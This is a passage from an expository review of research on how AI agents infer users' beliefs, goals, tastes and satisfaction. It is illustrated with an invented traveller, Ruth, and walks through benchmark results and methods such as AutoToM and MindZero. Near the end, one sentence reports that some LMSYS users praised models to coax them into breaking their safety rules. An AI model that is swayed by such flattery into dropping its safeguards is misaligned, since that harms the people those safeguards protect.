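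The models were able to write those answers. When the researchers asked for four responses representing "diverse values", without naming any values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The paper concludes that models have learned about values other than the ones they express by default. This suggests that a model may be able to serve an unusual user well once it has evidence that the user is unusual.

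### Reasoning about one mind

To find that reason, a model has to infer what a person believes and wants from what they do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o applies a consistent account, human-like or not, of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

In the first setting, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. The box and basket each hold apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about what is inside and may like or dislike each fruit, but never dislikes both. The second setting has the same structure but takes place at a film festival. A film starting in 5 minutes replaces the box, one starting in 90 minutes replaces the basket, and action and romance replace the fruits. Every situation in one setting has an exact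 counterpart in the other, so a model with a general understanding of people should give matching answers.

GPT-4o's predictions in the fruit setting agreed best with a model of human reasoning that combined beliefs, desires and effort. But its answers in one setting were a poor predictor of its answers in the other. The correlation between settings was 0.78 when it inferred beliefs, 0.48 when it predicted actions, 0.39 when it inferred beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 when it inferred desires alone. Some mismatch may be reasonable, because an 85-minute wait is a bigger sacrifice than a short walk, but this hardly seems enough to explain a correlation of 0.18.

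The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's inferences were consistent with its own predictions. If it inferred from a character's walk to the basket that they disliked apples, it should also predict that someone who dislikes apples would walk to the basket. It often failed this check in both settings. An agent with the same weakness might infer from Ruth's bookings that she avoids stops and then predict that she will book a flight with a stop.

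On a second benchmark, models were too ready to revise a guess. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,415 items in which a character holds a belief and then sees, hears, tastes or otherwise senses something new. For example, Noor believes her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her good reason to change her mind, but noticing a carton of almond milk nearby doesn't, because that milk may not have gone into her cup. Models had to decide whether the character should revise the belief and, in a separate task, choose what the character now believes.

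| | Should the belief change? | What is the belief now? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 61% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 67% | 75% |
| People | 94% | 94% |

Of the 18 models, MiniMax-M2.5 did best on the first task and Kimi-K2-Thinking on the second. Most errors came from cues like the carton, which are relevant but too weak to justify a change. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 percentage points higher on cues that did justify a change than on these weak ones, and even MiniMax-M2.5 had a gap of 46 points. When the models had to choose the character's belief after a weak cue, they chose the new belief outright in 49% of their answers.

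Ruth's agent would make the same mistake if it saw her shorten one email and concluded that she wants all her emails short. That would be the opposite error to continuing to treat her as a typical user. A carton on the counter is some evidence of almond milk, so Noor might reasonably become less sure of the oat milk, but the benchmark's yes-or-no task gives models no credit for recognising this. The human score also comes from only three graduate students.

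GPT-4o, the only model in the first study and the newest closed model in the second, dates from 2024. Later models do much better on some tests. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeated games against computer opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people and inferred more accurately how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 completed about 80% of tasks that required planning actions to lead others to particular beliefs. It did better than people, though changes of context affected it more than them.

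The improvement is uneven. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested late-2026 models on questions about who believes what, designed so that the reasoning for a simpler question would not be enough to answer them. On questions about what one character believes, GPT-6 Sol answered 92% correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 69.5%. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, their scores fell to 62% and 33%. An agent faces the second kind of question if it needs to know what Ruth thinks her host in Lisbon has been told. At four layers of belief, the average across four models was 20%. People answered 33% correctly overall, but unlike the models, they could not reread the stories.

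Models may also have an ability that they don't use until someone prompts them to. In another of Sohail and colleagues' games, GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, but it did about as well as people when the researchers had it predict its opponent's move before choosing its own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models match people on static tests of theory of mind but don't reliably use what they infer when they plan.

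All of these tests supply the evidence that a model needs. The story states what Noor tasted, and the opponent's past moves are on record. But Ruth's agent may have only a request and a date. Even a perfect reasoner would then have to assume that she wants what the typical traveller wants, so better theory of mind can only fix errors that come from misreading evidence.

### What the typical guess costs

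In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate how much users lose when a system ignores who they are. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how much users value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how widely users differ on each. They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from those estimates and gave them answers from ten models to 4,916 requests.

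The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average appeal of the ten models. A system given only the request, which picked the best of the ten answers for the average user, had a predicted win rate of 54% against always using Gemini, where 50% would mean no improvement. A system also given the user's tastes had a win rate of 65%. Information about the user's tastes accounted for 69% of the total gain on the paper's measure of how much users value an answer. The personalised system also tended to pick models with lower benchmark scores, so the answer a user likes best often comes from a lower-scoring model.

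The averages in these data don't show how much users disagree. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without. The split on emoji is 54% to 46%, close to the 55% and 45% in the invented example above. Users disagree less about length than in that example, since only 9% prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal.

Most of this loss seems avoidable if the system knows what the user likes. The researchers wrote up to four plain instructions for each of 100 simulated users, such as a preference for concise answers or for tables, and added them to Gemini's prompt. The resulting answers beat Gemini's usual ones 68% of the time when judged by the intended user's tastes, but only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's. Gemini could already write an answer the intended user would like, but it needed the instructions to identify which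 one. When the system that picks among ten answers instead had to learn a user's tastes by showing pairs of answers, 40 comparisons raised its win rate from 53% to 60%.

These figures are predictions about simulated users, and the same estimates that defined the users' tastes were also used to judge the answers. Links account for 42% of the gain from written instructions, and the method credits links even if they don't work. If links had no value, the win rate with instructions would fall from 68% to 61%. Picking among ten answers requires generating all ten. When the system had to choose a model in advance, using the request and 40 past comparisons, its win rate was only 54%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Fradkin and colleagues expect the exact numbers to go out of date quickly.

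The study also measures tastes in how an answer looks and reads, which are only part of what an agent has to get right. An unwanted table wastes a few seconds of Ruth's time, but an agent that books a flight she doesn't want could make her lose a night's sleep. Arena seldom links votes to the same person over time, so the researchers could not tell lasting differences between people from changes in one person's mood. They assumed that the differences last. If many of them are only moods, what an agent learns about Ruth's tastes will be less useful a few days later.

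## Inferring a goal from a sequence of actions

Ruth's tastes may last for years, but her goal changes with each task, so her agent has to infer it mainly from what she is doing now. The agent receives a log of steps, each pairing a screen with the action she took on it. Suppose she is planning another trip. She types "Madrid 12 March" into a search engine, looks up flights for one adult returning on the 14th, goes to the website of a large events venue and opens its map. The agent has to turn these steps into a statement of her goal.

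*Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) describes this task as the reverse of interface automation, in which an agent receives an instruction and works out what to click. Developers of automation agents had already collected instructions along with the screens and clicks of people carrying them out. Researchers can reuse this data by showing a model the clicks and checking whether it recovers the instruction.

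The same log of actions often fits several goals. For example, "fly to Madrid" and "fly to Madrid as cheaply as possible" can lead to identical clicks. Even people disagree about the goal behind a log. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern et al., 2025) cites an earlier test in which people's descriptions of the goal matched for 80% of logs from websites and 76% of logs from phones. The paper suggests treating these figures as a practical ceiling for models.

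The 2024 paper also assumes that the person in the log achieved their goal, but real users often don't. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to delete all emails from a particular sender and finds none. The log contains no deletion, so nobody could infer the goal from it.

### Prompting with the whole log

The simplest procedure is to give a model every step and ask for the goal. Cohen and colleagues got the best results from this approach with a chain-of-thought prompt that has the model first write out what the user seems to want at each step, then combine these descriptions into one goal.

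This approach needs no training examples, but the model must take in all the screenshots at once. Qwen2 VL 7B, a small model, couldn't always do so, so the researchers dropped screenshots at random from the longest logs. Small models also struggled to write good notes that covered the whole log. Developers would still like to use small models because they can run on the user's phone, so screenshots of emails and bank balances never have to leave it.

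### Summarising each step first

The second procedure, which Cohen and colleagues designed for small models, splits the work into two stages. In the first, the model summarises one step at a time, with the steps just before and after it for context. Each summary has one field for the relevant contents of the screen and another for what the user did. For Ruth's latest step, the fields might contain "events venue website, map of halls and entrances" and "opened the map".

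A third field holds any guesses about why the user acted, and the program deletes this field before the second stage. The researchers added it because the model kept speculating about the user's intent, which could mislead the second stage, and putting the guesses in their own field made them easy to remove.

In the second stage, a fine-tuned model reads all the summaries and writes the goal. In the first attempts at fine-tuning, the summaries sometimes left out details that appeared in the correct goal, such as a date, so the model learned to add details it had no evidence for. Using a larger model to remove anything the summaries didn't mention from each training goal fixed this.

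To score the results, they broke each goal into facts, such as the destination, the date and the number of passengers. Precision is the share of the model's facts that are in the correct goal, and recall is the share of the correct goal's facts that the model found. The table gives F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Procedure | Model | Websites | Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
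| Whole log, prompted | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B (small) | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Whole log, fine-tuned | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B (small) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Summaries first | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B (small) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Whole log, prompted | Gemini 1.5 Pro (large) | 0.73 | 0.63 |

With summaries, the small model did about as well as the large one. Scores on Android apps were lower partly because nobody had checked that those logs matched their instructions. When experts wrote new goals for 100 of the Android logs, the small model with summaries scored 0.70 and the large model 0.72. These models are now old, and current ones may not need summaries as much.

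The first-stage summaries left out 16% of the facts in the correct goals, and the second stage dropped 18% of those that remained. Of the facts in the final goals, 8% appeared in none of the summaries. When the model summarised each step without the neighbouring steps as context, F1 on websites fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

The two-stage procedure uses more computation than a single prompt, but much of it can happen while the user is still clicking. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a version that skips the summary of the final screen would cost about $407 per million goals and return a goal 0.24 seconds after the last click. Prompting the same small model with the whole log would cost $247 per million goals and take 0.43 seconds. The large model costs more than 30 times as much per token as the small one.

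In this study, a good goal describes only what happened in the log. For Ruth, that might be "find a flight to Madrid for one adult, 12 to 14 March, and look at the venue's map". An agent could repeat or finish the task from this description. It doesn't explain why she is going, and a model that added "for a conference" would lose points for precision. But knowing the reason would help an agent suggest a hotel or a restaurant.

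### Working backwards from possible goals

An agent can infer such reasons by inverse planning. It lists the goals Ruth might have, estimates how likely she would be to take her latest action if she had each goal, and updates the goals' probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before she opened the venue map, the agent gave a holiday a probability of 0.5, a conference 0.3 and a family visit 0.2. Suppose also that 60% of people going to a conference would open a venue map at this point, compared with 10% of people on a holiday or a family visit.

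| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of opening the map | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Conference | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Family visit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each one by this total gives the posteriors. A conference is now the most likely explanation. The posteriors become the priors for Ruth's next action, so the agent can keep updating as the log grows. They also give the agent a measure of its uncertainty, which it will need to decide whether to act on the guess or ask her.

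But suppose Ruth is going to Madrid for a concert, which isn't on the list of goals. She next opens the venue's seating plan. Few people with any of the listed goals would do this, so say the likelihoods are 0.02 for a holiday, 0.02 for a conference and 0.01 for a family visit. The posteriors become 0.21, 0.75 and 0.04. The agent is now slightly more confident in a conference, even though the seating plan is poor evidence for one, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other.

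If the total that the agent divides by is very low, none of the listed goals explains the action well, and the agent could respond by looking for new ones. Averaged over the listed goals, the probability of opening the map was 0.25, but the probability of then opening the seating plan was only 0.019. Suppose a concert had been on the list from the start with a prior of 0.05, and the other priors were scaled down to make room. If concert-goers open the map 70% of the time and the seating plan 50% of the time, the concert's posterior would now be 0.79. An agent could also reserve some probability for "something else", but it would then have to decide how likely each action is under a goal it can't describe.

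### AutoToM

Early inverse-planning systems needed a researcher to write out the possible goals and a model of how people act on them. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for both. The language model extracts what happened and what the person did, then proposes the few mental states that seem relevant to the question, such as a belief or a goal. It suggests possible values for each and discards the implausible ones. Finally, it estimates the likelihoods, which the program combines into a posterior.

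AutoToM then checks whether this first attempt was good enough, using a utility score:

U = −H − αn

H is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options and zero when one option is certain. The number of mental states in the model is n, and α is a small penalty for each one. If U is too low, AutoToM adds another mental state or goes back one more step in the story.

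In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model left out what she did next and gave each answer a probability of 50%. H was therefore 0.693, and a penalty of 0.04 brought U to −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her action and goal to the model. These help because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start arranging roses she knows are damaged.

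Across five theory-of-mind benchmarks, AutoToM answered 81% of questions correctly. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, answered 63% correctly by itself. The gap was widest on questions about people looking for things at home, where AutoToM scored 76% and GPT-4o scored 44%. Including every earlier step of a story made AutoToM less accurate and made it use more computation. Accuracy apparently fell because some steps were distracting, which could also be a problem for agents with long logs.

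AutoToM makes many calls to a language model for each question. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that it sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, leaves out a mental state that matters, or estimates likelihoods badly when several hypotheses are similar. Questions like the one about Kavya also come with a list of possible answers that always includes the correct one, whereas Ruth's log has no such list. A test based on confidence might not catch the missing concert, because the agent became more confident in the wrong answer.

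### MindZero

An agent that has to update its guess after every click can't wait for dozens of model calls. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to write several possible goals, each with a probability, in a single response. Their method needs no record of what people were really trying to do. It rewards the model for goals that explain the observed actions:

R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

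Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. A separate planner or language model estimates how likely the actions are under each goal. The prior P(goalᵢ) can be the same for every goal or based on a language model's estimate of how plausible the goal is. The last term, again the entropy, rewards the model for spreading its probability over more than one goal.

Ruth's venue map shows what this reward encourages. If the model gives a conference a probability of 100%, the reward is log 0.18, or −1.71. If it leaves the probabilities at their priors, the reward is −1.77. The highest reward for these three goals is −1.39, which the model gets by giving exactly the posteriors in the table. After the seating plan, the highest reward is −5.34 without the concert on the list and −3.81 with it, so the training also favours a model that adds the missing goal to its list.

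MindZero was tested as a helper in a simulated home. It watched a simulated person start a task, such as setting a table, and tried to fetch what they would need next. The score was how much faster the person finished with help. Without extra training, the small model Qwen3-4B gave a speedup of 2%. MindZero training raised this to 19%, compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9% for GPT-5.2, both with extended reasoning switched off.

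In a simpler grid world, where the person was trying to bring two coloured blocks together, MindZero gave speedups of 23% and 25% with two small models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Considering several possible goals at once helps to prevent this. When the researchers trained the household model to give only its best guess, the speedup fell from 19% to 10%. Without the entropy term, it fell to 5% because the model became too confident too early.

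Twelve people each did four household tasks in the simulator. MindZero made them 20% faster and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23% faster, but the difference between the two models was too small to be statistically reliable. Running MindZero takes about as much computation as running the small model it started from, though training it takes extra computation.

The method also depends on the source of its likelihoods and priors. The goal of wanting every object in the house can get a high likelihood because it would explain almost any action, so the household version needs a sensible prior to penalise such goals. One of the small models couldn't write its goals in the required format, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on another model's answers, and its speedup was only 4%. Nobody has yet shown similar gains on logs of clicks and searches, where goals are more varied than in a simulated kitchen.

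### Adding the user's history

The prior of 0.3 for a conference in Ruth's example was invented, but a real agent could estimate it from her earlier trips. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such history helps, using two months of phone records from 91 people. It took 775 tasks in which the person's past behaviour showed a clear preference, such as always using a particular shopping app, and rewrote the instructions to leave the preference out.

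Agents performed much worse with the vague instructions. On a score that gives more weight to early steps, GPT-5.1 fell from 52 to 23 and Qwen3-VL from 53 to 27. Agents still chose the right type of action, such as tapping or typing, almost as often as before, but they made mistakes such as opening the wrong app.

Lyu and colleagues built a memory called HIM-Agent to recover the missing details. It groups past records with similar instructions and action sequences, then keeps the most typical record from each group. When a vague instruction arrives, the agent receives the record from the matching group. This raised Qwen3-VL's score from 27 to 42, closing about 60% of the gap to its score with full instructions. Giving the model similar individual records without grouping them raised its score to only 35.

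HIM-Agent also looks for routines, which are tasks that recur at consistent times and in consistent situations, so that an agent can suggest one without instruction. This worked less well. At 100 moments when the user needed no help, GPT-5.1 made a suggestion 62% of the time with recent records and 49% with HIM-Agent. Several other models made unwanted suggestions more than 90% of the time.

These results probably overstate how much history helps in everyday use. The researchers chose tasks where the history contained the answer, but for most users, most activity was one-off. HIM-Agent also does little for new users.

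*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores explanations of past intents instead of the actions. An entry for Ruth might record that she highlighted a technical term in an article because she wanted to compare it with one she already knew. For a new case, IntPro can answer immediately or list a few candidate intents and retrieve her three most similar explanations for them. Training rewards it for answering easy cases directly and for retrieving explanations on hard ones.

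The table compares the accuracy of IntPro, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, with that of three alternatives on three datasets. In the first dataset, readers highlighted text for one of 12 reasons. The second contains sitcom dialogue with 30 possible intents, and the third contains posts from Chinese social media.

| Method | Highlighted text | Sitcom dialogue | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|---|
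| GPT-4o, no history | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved history | 37% | 42% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to give only the answer | 46% | 65% | 75% |
| IntPro | 48% | 67% | 77% |

History helped GPT-4o, especially on social media posts. But most of IntPro's advantage over GPT-4o seems to come from ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples, since a model fine-tuned to give only the answer came within about two percentage points of IntPro. More history can also lower accuracy. When IntPro had to use the library every time, its accuracy fell on all three sets, and on the sitcom dialogue it did worse than with no library at all. When use was optional, it used the library in 14% to 27% of cases.

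IntPro needs labelled intents for training and some past records for each user. It also chooses from a fixed set of labels, so, like an inverse planner with an incomplete list of goals, it can't identify an intent that is missing from the set.

### Writing the need down before choosing

An agent can also use a log to state the user's need before acting on it. *SmartAgent*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, describes a three-step version called Chain-of-User-Thought. The agent first operates an app until it reaches a list of options, such as flights from Hangzhou to Jinan. It then reviews the actions so far and writes down what the user seems to need, for example an economy ticket in two days. Finally, it marks each option yes or no.

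The researchers trained and tested the agent on 144 tasks from Meituan, a Chinese app for food, travel and other services. Ten annotators carried out the tasks, starting from needs they had drawn up with the researchers. In the version published as *SmartAgent* (2024), the needs the agent wrote down had an average similarity of 0.71 to the correct ones, but it chose the right items only 24% of the time. An agent trained without the step of writing down needs did so 31% of the time.

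Writing the need down therefore made the final choice worse, at least in this small dataset with an old model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suspect that errors build up along the chain because the agent relies too heavily on what it has written. Google's two-stage procedure also passes text from one stage to the next, but it deletes the guesses first, which may be part of why its intermediate step helped. Users can also read and correct a written need, an advantage that these scores don't measure.

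### From a vague search to a purchase

Most of these tests use goals that researchers assigned or labels that annotators chose. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real purchases. The benchmark contains 5,648 shopping sessions from a video platform with a built-in shop. Each session starts with a search and ends with a purchase within 30 minutes. The agent gets up to 60 days of the shopper's earlier activity, on average 187 videos, livestreams and products, and must pick out the item the person bought.

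Each session includes the shopper's earliest search that fits the eventual purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and their last specific search before the purchase, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The options are products the shopper looked at during the session, about 14 on average, and at least nine of the rejected ones are in the same category as the purchase. A random guess would therefore be right about 7% of the time.

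The table shows how often each method ranked the purchased item first. UniSAR is a conventional shopping-search model that the researchers trained on users' past searches and purchases. ReAct is a common way of building agents, in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up, here in the shopper's history and the product details.

| Method | Early, vague search | Late, specific search |
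|---|---|---|
| UniSAR | 25.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2, single prompt | 25.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with ReAct | 26.2% | 43.3% |

When the search was specific, GPT-5.2 easily beat the conventional model, and looking things up helped it further. When the search was vague, both advantages disappeared. The difficulty was in choosing among similar products. When the researchers replaced the options with random ones from the whole dataset, GPT-5.2 found the right item 96% of the time, even from the vague search. Earlier tests that used random alternatives would not have revealed this problem.

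The language models gained little from history. Sixty past records from the relevant category raised GPT-5.2's score on vague searches from 23.8% to 25.6%. The records did contain useful information, since UniSAR's score rose from 14.1% to 25.9%.

Yang and colleagues had three language models grade each stage of the agents' work, with human checks, to find out where the agents went wrong. Agents often first misjudged what a vague search was for, then inferred the wrong preferences from the shopper's history and used them to recommend items. ReAct sometimes made this worse, because agents that had misunderstood the search also looked up the wrong things. Agents were better at finding product details than at finding relevant parts of the shopper's history, and they had trouble summarising preferences even when the search was specific.

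The VQRA method is meant to improve the first stage. GPT-4.1 rewrites the vague search using the shopper's history before another model chooses a product. This raised the score of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning from 24.2% to 26.9%, the best result for vague searches. The same model scored 37.0% when given the shopper's own specific search, so rewriting closed only about a fifth of the gap.

Some of that difference may be impossible to recover from history. Between the two searches, the shopper looked at products and may have changed their mind or formed new opinions, like the shopper modelled in *Beyond expert users*. Someone who searched for "campus ootd" may not have wanted long sleeves until they saw some. A purchase is also an imperfect record of what a person wanted, since it depends on what the platform showed them and what was in stock. Because APeB includes only very active users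 who compared many products, its scores may not apply to people who know what they want and buy it straight away.

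## Reading satisfaction and emotion from behaviour

Once an agent has acted on its guess about a goal, it needs to know whether the user is happy with the result. Suppose Ruth asks for restaurants near her hotel in Lisbon, gets a list of ten, and replies "Which of these are open on Monday?" She may be annoyed that the list didn't include opening days, or she may be happy with it and choosing where to go.

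### Tone, satisfaction and mood

The easiest part of reading sentiment is classifying the tone of a text, such as deciding whether "the room was filthy" is positive or negative, because the words express the feeling. The experiment with Amazon reviews showed that models could do this well by 2017.

Judging whether a user is satisfied with the agent is harder. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Fluent Responses* that satisfaction depends on whether an answer met the person's needs, goals or preferences, so it isn't simply positive sentiment. A user who writes "Thanks anyway" is polite but disappointed. Another who writes "Oh no, the museum is shut on Monday!" sounds unhappy, although the agent has just saved them a wasted trip.

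An agent may also have to infer a user's mood from an event or action, such as a late dinner alone, when the user hasn't stated a feeling. Only the user knows how they felt about the dinner, whereas any careful reader can check a label for tone against the text.

Behaviour is ambiguous for the same reason. If Ruth edits a draft, she may dislike it or have had a new idea while reading it. If she rewords a request, the agent may have misunderstood her, or she may have learned from its answer what to ask for. If she goes silent, she may have given up or finished. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for adapting a model to one user, assumes only that people's interventions are on average attempts to get a more satisfying answer. It accepts that a given follow-up may just move the task forward.

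### What people think and don't type

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, collected the private reactions that chat logs lack. In their study, 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing. While chatting, participants noted why they sent a message and how they felt about an answer, in notes the model did not receive. About 72% of the reactions were plain approval, 3% were partial satisfaction, and 24% were complaints about the content, style or scope of an answer.

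People mostly extended the task whether or not they had liked the answer, so what they did next was a weak sign of their reaction. They extended or built on the previous task in 57% of their messages and retried or revised it in only 3%. Suppose 60% of satisfied users and 55% of dissatisfied users extend the task (invented figures). If the prior probability of dissatisfaction is 24%, seeing a user extend the task lowers it only to 22%.

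Their wording revealed more, but not much. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the messages from the same conversations contained 450, so an agent that caught every complaint in the messages would still miss more than half of the cases in the notes. Jin and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message where there was one. The models' inferences averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the person's own note, between minimal and partial overlap. Having to write reactions down may have made people's opinions sharper than usual, and another language model scored the similarity.

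Saito and colleagues tested whether a model can tell from a user's next message that they disliked the last answer. They used 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of these messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The score was the share of messages flagged by the model that did follow a disliked answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, so random guessing would score about 17.8%.

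GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's next message. Its score fell to about 20% when it was also given the answer the user was responding to, perhaps because it misclassified changes of topic as annoyance. BERT-small, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, scored 33%. But it scored 32% from the assistant's answer alone, so the user's reaction added almost nothing.

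Including the user's previous message sometimes helped. For example, one person asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then replied "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as abrupt next to the earlier request. One method that searches for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when given the previous message as well. However, the dataset is small, and these scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers split it.

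Information about the user also helps a model predict satisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 answers from Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. The 90 users in these conversations had rated the answers from 1 to 5. Without any information about the user, the model Qwen3-8B's predictions had a best correlation of 0.21 with these ratings. The correlation reached 0.36 when the model was given a summary of how the same user had rated answers to other kinds of task, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person.

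Part of this gain probably comes from learning how generously someone rates. A method that reused the user's rating of a similar past answer, without judging the new answer, had a correlation of 0.33. But it was worse at finding the answers that users disliked, which are the ones an agent most needs to find.

When users neither rate nor reply, developers can look at finer behaviour. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies such signals because chatbots produce few of the clicks that search engines learn from. It collected 1,336 question-answering interactions from 59 people and found that their behaviour was highly diverse and depended strongly on the length of the answer. A user who spends a minute on a reply may therefore find it fascinating, or may just need that long to read it.

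### Feedback in chat logs

Public logs of chatbot conversations contain a lot of unsolicited user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled about a hundred conversations from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, a log of people comparing models. Each user message after the first received one of six labels: praise, a rephrased request, a complaint that explains the correction, a complaint without that explanation, a request for something missing, or no feedback.

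In their 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, got a far lower figure from the same log. They had GPT-4o look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. It found at least one of these signs in only 12.8% of 148,715 conversations.

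The small hand-labelled sample may explain some of this gap, but the definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first answer left something out. Jin and colleagues would probably class it as an extension of the task. The reported rate of feedback therefore depends heavily on whether a request for more counts as a complaint.

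Logs also show more dissatisfaction than private notes do. GPT-4o found signs of dissatisfaction in about two and a half times as many WildChat conversations as signs of satisfaction, whereas approval outnumbered complaints three to one in the notes that Jin and colleagues collected. The users and models were different, which may explain part of the gap, but Shi and colleagues also warn that people are more likely to comment when something is wrong. An agent that learned only from comments would underestimate how often it had done well.

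Automatic labelling adds errors of its own. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. GPT-4o did better with the criteria that Shi and colleagues gave it. Its agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other to a similar degree.

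Even correctly labelled praise can be a bad guide. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from people who praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules.

### Whether training on feedback helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, once when given the complaint and once when given only the request. They then fine-tuned two small models on each set of answers. The table gives the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, a benchmark of longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

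| Model and benchmark | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped with short questions but hurt with long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write long requests have already said what they want, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

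Shi and colleagues report larger gains, though most of these don't come from user feedback. They turned users' complaints into pairs of better and worse answers and trained small models on these pairs. The win rate of one model, Phi 3, on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 15% to 32%. But GPT-4o had written the better answers, and training Phi 3 on GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts, without user feedback, raised its win rate to 31%. When the small models wrote their own answers, training with feedback beat training without it by 1 to 7 percentage points.

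Scoring by a model may hide some of the benefit of user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers from real conversations, both with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53% and 26%. The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which answer was better in the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

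If judges overlook real fixes, benchmarks that rely on them will undervalue feedback. However, another automated check labelled the fixes in these conversations, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers (0.24 on the scale above). The judge also made mistakes in a cleaner experiment, where the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the automated check agreed well with people. In that experiment, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen.

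Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model separate feedback that should apply to everyone from feedback that reflects one person's taste. The model classed 48% of the feedback as applying to everyone. The rest included messages like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A developer training one model for everybody would discard that message, but it would be useful to a personal agent.

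Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labelling feedback altogether. Their method compares how likely the model finds each token of its own answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

A = log [P(token | request, next message) / P(token | request)]

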